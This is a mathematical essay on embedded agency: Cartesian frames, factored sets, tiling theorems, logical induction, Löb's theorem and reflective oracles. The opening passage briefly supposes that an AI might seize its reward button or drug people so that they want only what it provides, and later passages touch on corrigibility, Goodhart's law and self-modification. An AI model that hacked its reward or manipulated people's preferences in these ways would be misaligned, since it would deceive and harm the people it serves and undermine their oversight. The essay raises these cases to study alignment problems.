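The successor also needs the right goals. If AIXI's programmers press a reward button whenever they like what it does, AIXI can get more reward by seizing the button than by working out what they want. Daniel Dewey proposed an agent that instead runs the expected outcome of each plan through the current box that issues rewards, so plans to tamper with the box get low scores. But somebody still has to specify what the box should reward. If the agent learns this from people, it may find it easier to change what they want,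 for example by giving them a drug that makes them want only the drug. A corrigible successor would let people correct such mistakes even when it had a reason to resist.

### Giving up options

Frames can represent one way for an agent to bind its later self. Garrabrant and colleagues define a commitment as deleting some of the agent's rows, which makes the committed agent an additive subagent of the earlier one.

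Deleting rows never lets an agent ensure anything new, because every remaining row was already there, so it is hard to see why an agent would commit to anything. Real commitments often help because others respond to them. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives the example of mutually assured destruction, where a country deters attacks by promising to retaliate. An agent that follows causal or evidential decision theory can't make this promise credible, because once the attack had happened, retaliating would only harm it further.

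We can include the enemy's response in a frame by adding a column for an enemy that attacks only countries that wouldn't retaliate. In that column, the row "retaliate if attacked" leads to peace. But that row leads to peace whether or not the country has committed to it, so the country gains nothing by deleting its other rows. The frame represents what a commitment gives up, but not why an agent would want to make it.

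### Yosef and Zoe choose a number

Most of the frames so far describe a single choice. *Time in Cartesian Frames* adds time with an example in which two players choose a three-digit binary number. Yosef picks the first digit, Zoe the second, and Yosef the third. Zoe may choose 0 or 1 regardless of the first digit, copy it, or reverse it. Yosef has the same four choices for the third digit, based on Zoe's, and he also picks the first digit. His frame therefore has eight rows and four columns:

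$$\begin{array}{l|cccc} & \text{Zoe: 0} & \text{Zoe: 1} & \text{Zoe: copy} & \text{Zoe: reverse}\\ \hline \text{0, then 0} & 000 & 010 & 000 & 010\\ \text{0, then 1} & 001 & 011 & 001 & 011\\ \text{0, then copy} & 000 & 011 & 000 & 011\\ \text{0, then reverse} & 001 & 010 & 001 & 010\\ \text{1, then 0} & 100 & 110 & 110 & 100\\ \text{1, then 1} & 101 & 111 & 111 & 101\\ \text{1, then copy} & 100 & 111 & 111 & 100\\ \text{1, then reverse} & 101 & 110 & 110 & 101\end{array}$$

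Yosef doesn't observe the second digit in this frame. If Zoe copies him, that digit depends on his first move, so her "copy" column contains some numbers with one second digit and some with the other. Yet he can take her digit into account when he picks the third.

To represent this, we externalize the first digit. We sort Yosef's eight policies into two groups of four, according to their first digit. The environment now determines which group applies, and the later Yosef picks one policy from each group. In general, let *B* be a partition of the agent's options *A*, and let *A*/*B* be the set of functions *q* that pick one option from each part. The new frame is

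$$(A/B,\ B\times E,\ \star)\qquad\text{with}\qquad q\star(b,e)=q(b)\cdot e$$

Yosef now has 4 × 4 = 16 rows. The environment has 2 × 4 = 8 columns, but merging duplicates leaves four, one for each combination of the first two digits. The 16 rows are all the ways to make the third digit depend on those two, so Yosef now observes the second digit.

Yosef has more options after giving up control of the first digit because his later self has to specify a third digit for both possible first digits. At the start, he chose the first digit himself, so planning a third digit to follow the first digit he wasn't going to pick would have made no difference, and the matrix didn't include such plans separately.

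### Less control, more observation

Garrabrant represents each moment as a partition of the possible histories of the world, with two histories in the same part if they agree up to that moment. Later partitions are finer, and externalizing each one produces a sequence of frames for a single agent. Each frame describes the agent from that moment on and is a multiplicative subagent of the frame before it. This view of time is updateless, because the later Yosef's frame still has columns in which he picked a different first digit.

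There are 256 sets of three-digit binary numbers. Counting the ones Yosef controls and observes at each stage shows how his position changes:

| | Rows | Columns | Controllable sets | Observable sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first digit | 8 | 4 | 162 | 2 |
| After the first digit | 16 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| After the second digit | 16 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| After the third digit | 1 | 8 | 0 | 256 |

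The two middle lines are the same because Yosef makes no choice while Zoe picks her digit.

Garrabrant proves in two lemmas that, as time passes in any such sequence, no uncontrollable set becomes controllable and no set stops being observable.

The first lemma holds because the later self is a member of the earlier self's team. Let the world be *f*(*x*, *y*, *z*), where *x* is the later self's choice, *y* is the rest of the earlier self's choice, and *z* is the environment's. If some *x*₀ guarantees *S* whatever *y* and *z* are, the earlier self can guarantee *S* by choosing *x*₀ with any *y*. The same argument applies to the complement of *S*, so the earlier self controlled everything the later self controls.

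For the second lemma, suppose the earlier self observes *S*, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be two options of the later self. For each part *b*, they prescribe the policies *q*₀(*b*) and *q*₁(*b*). The earlier self has a policy that follows *q*₀(*b*) if *S* holds and *q*₁(*b*) if it doesn't. In every column, this combined policy leads to the same world as *q*₀(*b*) or *q*₁(*b*), and those two agree about everything that has already happened. The combined policy therefore also belongs to *b*, so the later self may pick it. Doing this for each part gives the later self the option "*q*₀ if *S* holds, *q*₁ if not".

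Garrabrant describes time as a ritual in which an agent trades control of the world for the ability to condition on it. But "observing" can mean very little. In the last line of the table, after the third digit, Yosef observes every fact about the number only because he has one option left, so no decision of his could fail to take a fact into account.

He was unsure whether this was the best way to treat time. He also suggested listing the pairs of questions where some part of the agent could settle the first while observing the second. The most detailed pairs form a trade-off between control and observation, which he thinks looks a lot like time. A sketched proof about the AI that tests for primes suggests that gaining observations over time is different from gaining them from a coarser description, contrary to another idea that the two might be the same.

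### A later self that might disagree

Neither lemma gives the earlier self a reason to trust the later one. Suppose the early Yosef wants the third digit to match the second, but will want them to differ by the time he picks the third. His frames are the same as those of a Yosef who never changes his mind, and both lemmas still hold.

Cartesian frames can at least measure how much of an agent's control depends on trusting its later self. If the early Yosef treats his later self as part of the environment, he controls only the first digit, which gives him two controllable sets instead of 162. He needs his later self to cooperate for the other 160.

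The first lemma is also a poor fit for robust delegation. Delegation is hard because the successor is more capable, but in Garrabrant's sequence the later self can never guarantee anything the earlier self couldn't, because the earlier frame already contains every plan the later self might carry out. If a successor will design a vaccine, today's agent already needs a row in which it designs one. A person drawing the frame from outside can include that row, but today's agent may have no idea how to design a vaccine.

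### Too many policies for a small agent

An agent that plans for its later selves in this way has a great many plans to compare. Demski and Garrabrant raise this problem for updateless decision theory. With |*A*| actions and |*O*| possible observations, there are |*A*| to the power |*O*| policies. We can see how fast this grows by letting Zoe choose more digits before Yosef picks the last one:

| Digits Zoe chooses | Yosef's policies at the start | After his first digit | Once he knows all her digits |
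|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 16 | 2 |
| 3 | 512 | 65,536 | 2 |
| 5 | about 8.6 billion | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 2 |
| 8 | about 2.3 × 10⁷⁷ | about 1.3 × 10¹⁵⁴ | 2 |

Each extra digit roughly squares the number of policies. If Yosef waits until he knows Zoe's digits and updates on them, he only has to compare two actions. Choosing a policy in advance protects him from a later self that ignores his earlier interests, but his earlier self, who knows less, then has to do the harder calculation. If an agent expects to become much smarter, its later self would be better suited to that calculation.

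### Pushing on a stand-in

Goodhart's law is a problem for anyone who gives a successor an approximate goal. Demski and Garrabrant distinguish four forms of it. In the regressional form, a coach who picks basketball players by height alone should expect them to be worse than their height suggests, because height is only loosely related to ability. In the extremal form, optimizing hard for a measure leads to unusual cases where it no longer tracks the goal. In the adversarial form, another agent manipulates the measure. In the causal form, someone tries to bring about the goal by changing a measure that is correlated with it but doesn't cause it, like carrying an umbrella to make it rain.

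Factored sets describe the causal form well. In the earlier example of the woman who usually takes her umbrella in rain and leaves it in sun, it rains on 90% of the days when she has it. But if we use the chimera function to change her plans so that she always takes it, the chance of rain is still 50%.

In general, changing factors outside a goal's history can't affect that goal, however strongly the goal and its stand-in are correlated. This helps state the problem, but Demski and Garrabrant say the only way to avoid causal Goodhart is to get counterfactuals right. To do that, the agent still has to find the right factors.

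Histories help less with the other forms. They can show that luck affects a test score and doesn't affect ability, but not how much of a high score is due to luck. They also don't show where a correlation will break down or who might want to exploit it.

One existing defense, the quantilizer, limits how hard an agent optimizes. It starts from a trusted distribution over actions, where the average error in its estimates is at most *c*, and picks at random from the best-looking fraction *f* of that distribution. Even if all the error is in those top actions, the expected overestimate is at most *c*/*f*. With an average error of one dollar, the expected overestimate is at most ten dollars when picking from the top 10% and a hundred when picking from the top 1%. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that a quantilizer has no particular reason to remain one when it improves itself or builds a successor.

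### What a result about trust looks like

A tiling theorem gives conditions under which an agent has no reason to change itself. In Demski and colleagues' definition, one agent trusts another if it doesn't prefer to modify the other given the chance. An agent's properties tile if its earlier selves trust its later ones not to need such changes. The definition also applies between different agents. An AI that trusted people in this sense would be content to let them shut it down or alter it, which is a central part of corrigibility. A frame can show whether a machine is able to prevent its shutdown, but not whether it would want to.

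The simplest theorem from Demski and colleagues concerns an updateless agent that chooses its whole policy at once. Some actions rewrite the agent's future responses, as when a robot resolders its own circuits. Every policy that includes such an action has a counterpart with the same outward behavior, in which the robot only pretends to solder and then acts as if it had. The theorem assumes that the world is fair, meaning that a policy's value depends only on its outward behavior. In a fair world, a robot may be penalized for walking east, but not for running on the wrong kind of chip. The two policies therefore have equal value, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

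Frames have a counterpart to this assumption. If the worlds record only outward behavior and its results, the robot that solders and the robot that pretends have the same world in every column. Their rows are then duplicates, which the theory already treats as one option. If the worlds also record the state of the circuits, the rows differ and the argument no longer applies. The earlier example of the AI that ran hot or cool also depended on the level of detail in the worlds.

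Demski and colleagues find this theorem unsatisfying because a single calculation fixes every response, so no self has to trust another. They therefore also study an older version of updateless decision theory, in which the agent chooses each response separately:

$$\pi^*(o)=\arg\max_{a}\ E\big(u\mid \pi^*(o)=a\big)$$

Here *π*\* is the agent's own policy, *o* is what it observes, *u* is its utility, and *E* is an average under its original beliefs. This agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, and we erase its memory of the first press but tell it which press it is on. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it gives probability *q* to its other self pressing red, red is worth 5*q* dollars and green 10(1 − *q*), so it presses red whenever *q* is above two thirds. An agent stuck pressing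 red in this way would have good reason to rewrite itself.

Their main theorem rules out such traps by assumption, and allows only modifications that fix a single response and don't trigger further modifications. Let *a*ₘ be an action that forces the response *ā* to some other observation, and let *â* be its harmless imitation. If *a* ranges over actions that don't modify the agent, then

$$\begin{aligned}E(u\mid a_m)&=E(u\mid \hat a\text{ and }\bar a)\\ &\le\max_{a,\,a'}E(u\mid a\text{ and }a')\\ &\le\max_{a}E(u\mid a\text{ and whatever response the agent judges best})\\ &=\max_{a}E(u\mid a)\end{aligned}$$

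The first line is a version of fairness. The second holds because the best pair of responses is at least as good as any particular pair. The third depends on the agent having faith in its other self's judgment. The last follows from the agent's knowledge that its other self uses the same rule, and from the assumption that the two coordinate. This is a case of Vingean reflection because the agent doesn't need to know which response its other self will choose.

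The faith assumption is very strong. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They present all these results as mathematical sketches.

An earlier paper, *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), makes an assumption much like fairness, that the agent's beliefs and utilities don't depend on its modifications. It concludes that designers don't need to punish self-modification to prevent the dangerous kinds. This matters because some modifications are useful, such as those that make an agent compute faster while behaving almost identically, and it may be hard to write a utility function that allows only the useful ones.

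*Tiling Without Omniscience* weakens the faith assumption. If the agent's estimate of its other self's choice can fall short by up to ε, modifying itself can look better than its best alternative by at most ε. The paper also proves that for a certain kind of learning agent, the average shortfall goes to zero over time. Self-modification may still sometimes look better to such an agent, but its average apparent advantage also goes to zero.

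The basic version of this result assumes that the agent's present and future choices are statistically independent. Without that assumption, the agent can prefer the worse of two actions. Suppose the first is worth 0.9 if the later response is good and 0.2 if it is bad, while the second is worth 0.8 or 0.1. The first is better whatever the response. But if the agent expects the bad response after the first action and the good one after the second, it values them at 0.2 and 0.8. The independence assumption is unnecessary if the agent accepts a policy that may not be the best one, or if it has to keep exploring.

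Factored sets could express this assumption, since two choices with no factor in common are independent in every factorizing distribution. But an agent's present and future selves usually share most of their reasoning, so their choices will usually share factors too. Garrabrant has suggested improving the tiling theorems in another way, by letting instances of an updateless agent communicate. *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025) records Demski's attempts to turn this idea into a proof.

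## Can they represent uncertainty about logic and reasoning about oneself?

Unlike ideal Bayesian agents, real agents can be unsure about facts that follow from their beliefs, because they have not yet worked them out. Demski and Garrabrant call this logical uncertainty. Cartesian frames and factored sets both have trouble representing it because they start from a set of possible worlds.

### A digit of pi

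*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) describes a computer with an input wire and an output wire. Someone who knows its program can be unsure of the output for two reasons. The input may depend on a coin toss that she hasn't seen, in which case she has to look at the coin. Or the program may compute whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even, in which case she can find out just by thinking for longer.

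Ordinary probability theory handles uncertainty about the coin but not about the digit. In that theory, if *A* implies *B*, then *B* is at least as probable as *A*. If the digit is in fact a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7, because in logic every statement implies every true statement. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

Possible worlds build in the same assumption. In the version of counterfactual mugging that uses a digit of pi, for example, an odd digit is odd in every logically possible world, so every agent trivially counts as observing whether it is odd. An agent that has calculated the digit would have the same frame and the same factored set as one that doesn't know it.

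We could add impossible worlds and remove them as the agent proves things, but frames don't always allow this. In the first frame for Newcomb's problem, the rows are "one box" and "both boxes" and the columns are "full" and "empty". Suppose the agent proves from the predictor's program that the prediction is always right. Then two of the worlds are impossible, the one where the agent takes one box and the opaque box is empty, and the one where it takes both and the opaque box is full. We can't delete just those two, because a frame needs a world in every cell. Deleting either column still leaves an impossible world, and deleting a row takes away one of the agent's options, so we have to draw a new frame.

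Factored sets have a similar problem. An agent might ask whether the digit is a 7 and whether it is odd, without having noticed that 7 is odd. It considers four worlds possible and can treat the two questions as factors. Once it notices, three worlds remain. Three is a prime number, so the set of worlds now has only the trivial factorization. The agent could use a larger factored set that maps to the three worlds, but the theory doesn't specify how to construct it from the old one.

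In a comment on *Time in Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant worries that frames are "a very updateless ontology", because they treat worlds that never come about as objects in their own right. He writes that logical uncertainty fits poorly with this assumption, and calls connecting the two "a major open problem".

The difficulty extends beyond Garrabrant's frameworks. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, no computable assignment of probabilities can be consistent with all the consequences of a rich enough theory. Demski and Garrabrant consider an agent that accepts some inconsistency and updates on each theorem it proves. None of the agent's hypotheses is then correct, and its beliefs keep swinging back and forth.

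### Betting on sentences

Logical induction addresses this problem by assigning probabilities to sentences instead of worlds. Garrabrant and colleagues treat each probability as the price of a share that pays a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, while a slow process proves one theorem after another. The prices form a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited amount. A trader is any strategy that an algorithm can generate in polynomial time, the usual standard for efficiency.

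For example, suppose one sentence states that a program outputs 0 on a certain input, and another that it outputs 1. If the prices are 70 and 60 cents, a trader can sell a share of each for a total of $1.30 and will owe at most a dollar. A market that kept making such mistakes would lose money without limit, so a logical inductor learns that the two sentences exclude each other long before it can run the program. Similarly, if no efficient method predicts the late digits of pi, the price of "this digit is a 7" settles near 10 cents. If it stayed at 20 cents, a trader who kept selling would gain 10 cents a share on average.

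A standard argument for Bayesian probability is that anyone who violates its laws will accept a set of bets that loses money for certain. To avoid all such bets, an agent would have to know every logical consequence of its beliefs. A logical inductor only has to avoid unlimited losses to traders whose strategies can be computed efficiently, so it can be rational without knowing whether a hard theorem is true.

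Garrabrant and colleagues constructed a computable algorithm that meets this criterion. They acknowledge that it uses resources inefficiently, that it doesn't select which questions to reason about, and that its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that takes. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) presents the algorithm as one way for an agent to form graded expectations about an unfamiliar program before the agent can prove what the program will do.

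### Which logical facts come first?

A logical inductor assigns probabilities to logical statements, but an agent also needs to know which logical facts depend on which. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's choice and the prediction may both be outputs of known programs, and the agent has to judge whether the prediction would have been different if it had chosen differently.

Garrabrant calls this kind of dependence logical causality. Soon after the discovery of logical induction, he and his colleagues considered inferring it from a logical inductor's probabilities, much as Pearl's methods infer causes from ordinary statistics. He now thinks this was doomed to fail, because many logical facts are functions of one another. Factored sets can handle such facts while Pearl's methods can't, so he considers factored sets much closer to the goal, though "still far from ready".

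A simple example shows what he hopes for. For two distant digits of pi, let *X* be whether the first is a 7, *Y* whether the second is a 7, and *Z* whether exactly one of them is. A logical inductor that can't predict the digits gives *X* and *Y* a probability of about 0.1 each and treats them as independent, so *Z* has a probability of about 0.18. *X* and *Z* are not independent, because the probability that the first digit is the only 7 is about 0.09, while independence would make it 0.1 × 0.18, or 0.018. The same goes for *Y* and *Z*. As with color, number and "grue", *X* and *Y* therefore both come strictly before *Z* in every factored set that fits. We want this order because we work out *Z* from the two digits.

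Now ask instead whether each digit is odd, and whether exactly one of them is. There are four equally likely outcomes:

| First digit odd? (*X*) | Second digit odd? (*Y*) | Exactly one odd? (*Z*) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | 1/4 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 1/4 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 1/4 |
| No | No | No | 1/4 |

Each question splits the outcomes evenly. For any two of the questions, each pair of answers has probability 1/4, which is 1/2 × 1/2, so the two questions are independent, even though their answers together determine the third.

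This is the pattern of two fair coins, which no factored set can match. If *X* were orthogonal to both *Y* and *Z*, it would also be orthogonal to the pair, which is impossible because *Y* and *Z* together determine *X*. The argument holds for any number of factors, so adding hidden ones won't help.

The best a factored set can do is match one of the three independences and treat the other two as coincidences. There are three ways to do this with two factors:

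| Factors | Orthogonal pair | Question that comes last |
|---|---|---|
| *X* and *Y* | *X* and *Y* | *Z* |
| *X* and *Z* | *X* and *Z* | *Y* |
| *Y* and *Z* | *Y* and *Z* | *X* |

The probabilities fit all three rows equally well. Only the first row makes sense, because nobody calculates a digit of pi by comparing it with another digit.

A small bias in one of the questions wouldn't be enough to decide between them. Suppose the second digit were odd with probability 0.51 and the first with probability exactly 0.5. Then *Y* would still be independent of both *X* and *Z*, and the same contradiction would follow with *Y* in place of *X*.

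Garrabrant expects this pattern to come up many times in logical induction, at least approximately. A logical inductor gives a probability of about one half to any yes-or-no fact that it can't predict better than a fair coin toss, and programs often compare such facts. Letting the inductor learn more doesn't help, because once it has proved that a digit is odd, the probability approaches one, and a fact with probability one is independent of everything. The evidence about logical causality therefore disappears as the inductor resolves its logical uncertainty.

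### An agent that does the opposite

Logical uncertainty is even harder to handle when the uncertain fact is about the agent itself. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to mapping an unfinished road when the builders will see the map and choose a route that proves it wrong. Like the liar's sentence "this sentence is not true", the map can't be correct, however much the mapmaker knows.

An agent can cause the same trouble by acting against a prediction of its own act. Suppose an agent must go left or right, and a predictor that is never wrong first announces which way it will go. There are two worlds. In *ℓ* the agent hears "left" and goes left, and in *r* it hears "right" and goes right. If either announcement would come true, the predictor picks the one it prefers:

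$$\begin{array}{l|cc} & \text{prefers left} & \text{prefers right}\\ \hline \text{go left whatever it hears} & \ell & \ell\\ \text{go right whatever it hears} & r & r\\ \text{do as predicted} & \ell & r\end{array}$$

The policy of doing the opposite of the announcement has no row, because neither world fits it. The first two rows let the agent control which announcement it hears, so it can't also observe the announcement, by the theorem that no fact is both controllable and observable. To observe it, the agent would need the option "go right if you hear left, and left if you hear right", which is the missing policy.

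This agrees with what Demski and Garrabrant say about such predictors. If an agent is set on doing the opposite of what is predicted, the predictor must either be fallible or not reveal its prediction to the agent. If the agent goes along with predictions, as in the third row, the predictor can steer it by choosing which one to announce. But the agent can choose a pattern of responses that suits it.

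Leaving a row out of the frame avoids the paradox but doesn't show how an agent could work out what it will do.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano's reflective oracles do address reasoning about oneself. If two programs each try to predict the other by running it, they loop forever. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can, such as whether a given program will ever stop. Normally an oracle can't answer such questions about programs that consult it. Those questions require a stronger oracle, which has the same limitation, and so on without end. A reflective oracle can answer questions about programs that consult it, and it avoids contradictions by answering at random when a definite answer would cause one.

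Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program is more likely to go left than right, then does the opposite of what the oracle answers. If the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the program goes left half the time. Neither direction is then more likely, so neither answer is wrong. Similarly, two rock-paper-scissors players who could otherwise predict and beat each other can each play every move with probability one third.

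Garrabrant has suggested a change to frames that might achieve something similar. At present, an agent that observes a fact must be able to respond to it in every possible way. He proposes a weaker kind of observation that allows only certain responses, such as continuous ones. Let *p* be the announced probability that the agent goes left, and let *f*(*p*) be the probability that it does so after hearing *p*. The announcement is correct if

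$$f(p)=p$$

Suppose an agent hears an announced probability *p* that it will go left, then goes left with probability *f*(*p*). If it always goes left when *p* is below one half and always goes right otherwise, every announcement is false. But if *f* is continuous, at least one announcement is correct. Even when the agent responds contrarily, with *f*(*p*) = 1 − *p*, an announcement of one half is correct. An agent could then respond to an accurate prediction of its own act without causing a paradox. Garrabrant thinks this might bring game theory into the framework, since two players could each choose a probabilistic strategy while knowing the other's, but he didn't develop the idea.

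A logical inductor avoids such paradoxes through its prices. For each day, there is a sentence that is true exactly if its price on that day is below 50 cents. If these sentences kept trading well below 50 cents, traders could profit by buying them, and if they kept trading well above it, by selling them. Their prices therefore approach 50 cents over time.

### Proofs about oneself

Agents that rely on proofs face a further limit, which also produced the spurious proof about the two bills. Let PA be Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers, and let □φ be the arithmetical sentence that expresses that φ has a proof in PA. Löb's theorem is then:

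$$\text{If PA proves }(\Box\varphi\to\varphi),\text{ then PA proves }\varphi.$$

Suppose an agent that reasons in PA builds a successor that does too, and the successor acts only on what it has proved. To approve this design, the agent would like to prove that whatever the successor proves is true, which means proving □φ → φ for every sentence φ. By Löb's theorem, it could then prove every sentence, including 1 + 1 = 3. So a consistent agent can't prove in general that its own proof system is trustworthy, even if it is. This is called the Löbian obstacle.

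An agent can sometimes prove that a weaker system is reliable, but then each successor would have to reason in a weaker system than the one before. Logical inductors avoid some of this difficulty because they rely on probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors learn to trust their future beliefs more than their current ones. Frames and factored sets don't include proofs or beliefs, so the obstacle has no counterpart in them.

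Löb's theorem can also help agents cooperate. Levine describes FairBot, a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma against another program whose code it can read. FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. When two FairBots meet, each one's choice depends on what it can prove about the other. Let φ be the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If φ has a proof, each FairBot can prove that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate and φ is true. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves φ, and both programs cooperate. If PA proves only true statements about the programs, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

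We can write the results as a frame, with the agent's program in the rows and its opponent's in the columns. C stands for cooperating and D for defecting, and the agent's move comes first:

$$\begin{array}{l|ccc} & \text{always C} & \text{always D} & \text{FairBot}\\ \hline \text{always C} & CC & CD & CC\\ \text{always D} & DC & DD & DD\\ \text{FairBot} & CC & DD & CC\end{array}$$

An agent that picks FairBot against these three opponents ensures that both players make the same move. No single choice could ensure this in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, where neither player can respond to the other. The frame represents this advantage exactly. But filling in the bottom right cell required Löb's theorem, and the theory of frames provides no way to work out that entry.

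The original FairBot may search for a proof forever. Critch's version checks only proofs up to a fixed length, and two copies cooperate if that limit is high enough. The required length is still an open problem, and Levine asks for explicit bounds that could be used to set a practical limit.

### A decision earlier than its proof

Being good at predicting others can harm an agent. In a variant of Newcomb's problem called agent simulates predictor, the agent has much more computing power than the predictor, so it can run the predictor's program and learn the prediction before it chooses. It then treats the prediction as settled and takes both boxes. But the predictor may be able to prove that the agent will reason this way, without simulating it in full, and so leave the opaque box empty. The agent then gets a thousand dollars, while an agent that took only the opaque box regardless would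 have gotten a million.

Garrabrant considers a version where the agent sees a proof that it will take a certain action. The agent's choice determines whether it sees the proof, and the proof must be much shorter than the agent's deliberation, or the agent couldn't comprehend it. He wants to say that the decision about how to respond to a proof comes before the proof in "logical time", and that some details of the proof are not "true inputs" for the agent.

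The frame with the left and right announcements supports his view of inputs. News that the agent can control isn't observable in the frame's sense, even though the agent receives it. Factored sets can express the claim about time. Let one factor be what the agent would do if it saw a proof that it takes both boxes, and let another be whether the predictor searches for such proofs. The proof appears only if the agent would take both boxes and the predictor searches, so its history contains both factors. How the agent would respond is therefore strictly before the proof, although the agent sees the proof before it acts.

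But this model has the same problem as the digit of pi. The agent's program already determines how it would respond, so the elements in which it responds differently are logically impossible. We added them by hand and chose what the predictor would do in them. Garrabrant only says that frames are a step towards making inputs and outputs a matter of degree, which might help with this puzzle.

### Agents that predict themselves

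Recent work on self-reference has mostly extended AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter describe two earlier variants. Reflective AIXI uses a reflective oracle, but it has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat improvements to itself. Self-AIXI is also uncertain about its own policy, so it predicts its future actions and plans only one step ahead.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* combines these ideas for worlds with several agents. Each hypothesis is a whole universe that includes the agent, so the agent predicts its own actions and learns about itself by observing them. The agent gives simpler universes more weight, and a universe is simpler to describe if its agents are alike, because their descriptions can share parts. The agent therefore starts out expecting others to resemble it. In a prisoner's dilemma against its twin, it takes its own cooperation as evidence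 that the twin will cooperate, so it cooperates.

Reflective oracles ensure that an agent's hypotheses include the true universe, even when the agent and others model each other. The paper proves that such agents come close to an equilibrium in which each agent's policy is the best response given its beliefs, including beliefs about how its actions correlate with other agents' actions. This is a substantial result about self-reference, but it doesn't solve logical uncertainty, because the agents are idealized as having unlimited computing power.

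These agents are built from Bayesian prediction and reflective oracles, without frames or factored sets. Philosophers are also still working on logical uncertainty. For example, *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) presents limits on what computable inductive logics can do.

A frame could contain the four results of the twins' game, but it wouldn't represent the agent's reason for cooperating, which is that the twin's likely move depends on the agent's own. To represent that dependence, each row would need its own probabilities for the columns. A single set of probabilities for the environment, which Garrabrant and colleagues propose adding to frames in future work, would not be enough.

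## Can an agent learn a frame or a factored set from experience?

An embedded agent has to learn its probabilities, and its view of what depends on what, from experience. It may learn a fact, such as whether it is raining, within a structure it already has. Cartesian frames represent this with observable sets, which never shrink as time passes. An agent may also use probabilities it already knows to infer the structure itself, for example that the weather comes before the umbrella. Factored sets handle this with a method called temporal inference. Finally, an agent may have to form beliefs when none of its hypotheses is true. Neither framework handles this case, which is the usual one for embedded agents.

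### When no hypothesis is true

A Bayesian agent gives each hypothesis *ν* a weight *w* and predicts with the weighted average *ξ*. Suppose the data come from a process *μ* that is one of the hypotheses. Then for every sequence *x* of observations,

$$\xi(x)=\sum_{\nu}w_\nu\,\nu(x)\ \ge\ w_\mu\,\mu(x)$$

In this case the learning problem is called realizable, and the inequality limits how badly the agent can do. A forecast that gave probability *p* to what happened has a loss of log₂(1/*p*) bits. The agent's total loss is then at most log₂(1/*w*) bits more than that of someone who knew *μ* from the start, where *w* is the weight of *μ*. If the true hypothesis has a weight of one in a thousand, the agent loses at most about ten extra bits over its whole life.

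If *μ* isn't among the hypotheses, it has no weight, so the inequality fails, and most guarantees for Bayesian agents fail with it. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only two hypotheses, that heads has probability 0.4 and that it has probability 0.6. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of 0.6 by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, which gives the leading hypothesis odds of about 4 × 10¹⁷ to one. Yet with probability one, the lead changes infinitely often, and the agent keeps becoming practically certain of one false hypothesis and then of the other.

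An agent smaller than its world can't hold the true hypothesis in full. More computing power doesn't solve this by itself, since even AIXI has no hypothesis for any world that contains a second AIXI.

Simpler learners have the same trouble modeling each other. Suppose each of two players considers every strategy that takes at most a minute per move. To find the best reply, a player has to work through all of these strategies, which takes longer than a minute, so each player's actual strategy is outside the set the other considers. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed what became known as the grain of truth problem, which is to find a reasonably large class of strategies that contains the best replies to beliefs about that class.

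Nash equilibrium gives a trivial solution. No player can gain by changing strategy alone, so players who all expect the same equilibrium have consistent beliefs, but they also have nothing to learn. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) reports that progress on richer classes was slow and that several researchers proved impossibility results.

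Frames and factored set models avoid the problem only by assumption, since the actual world is always one of the worlds in the set.

### Inferring what comes first

Temporal inference starts from a finite set Ω of worlds that an observer can tell apart, along with some facts about which questions are independent. Garrabrant puts these facts in an "orthogonality database", two lists of triples (*X*, *Y*, *Z*). The first list contains triples for which *X* must be orthogonal to *Y* given *Z*, and the second contains triples for which it must not be. The fundamental theorem justifies inferring these facts from a probability distribution if the independences in it are not coincidences.

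Garrabrant then looks for factored set models of Ω in which every entry in the database holds. A model is a factored set *S* with a function from *S* to Ω, so it can contain hidden factors. If one model fits, infinitely many do, because we can always add factors that the function ignores. The database implies that *X* is before *Y* if *X* is strictly before *Y* in every model that fits. Adding entries to the database never removes such a conclusion.

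Suppose someone sends bits over a noisy line. Of the bits sent, 30% are 1, and the line flips 20% of all bits at random. An observer has two columns of bits, *X* and *Y*, but doesn't know which column is the message and which is what arrived. Let *V* be whether the two bits differ. The probabilities are:

| | *Y* = 0 | *Y* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| *X* = 0 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| *X* = 1 | 0.06 | 0.24 |

The bits differ 20% of the time whether *X* is 0 or 1, so *X* is independent of *V*. But they differ about 10% of the time when *Y* is 0 and 37% when *Y* is 1, so *Y* is not independent of *V*. *X* and *Y* aren't independent of each other either.

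The talk *Finite Factored Sets* includes a proof that *X* is then strictly before *Y*. The proof needs only two entries: *X* is orthogonal to *V*, and *V* is not orthogonal to itself, which means *V* isn't certain. In any model that fits, the histories behave as follows.

1. *Y* and *V* together determine *X*, so every factor in *h*(*X*) is in *h*(*Y*) or *h*(*V*).
2. *h*(*X*) and *h*(*V*) have no factor in common, so *h*(*X*) is contained in *h*(*Y*).
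3. *X* and *Y* together determine *V*, so *h*(*V*) is also contained in *h*(*Y*).
4. *V* isn't certain, so *h*(*V*) contains at least one factor. That factor is in *h*(*Y*) but not in *h*(*X*), so *h*(*X*) is strictly smaller than *h*(*Y*).

The observer can conclude that *X* is the message, whatever hidden factors there may be.

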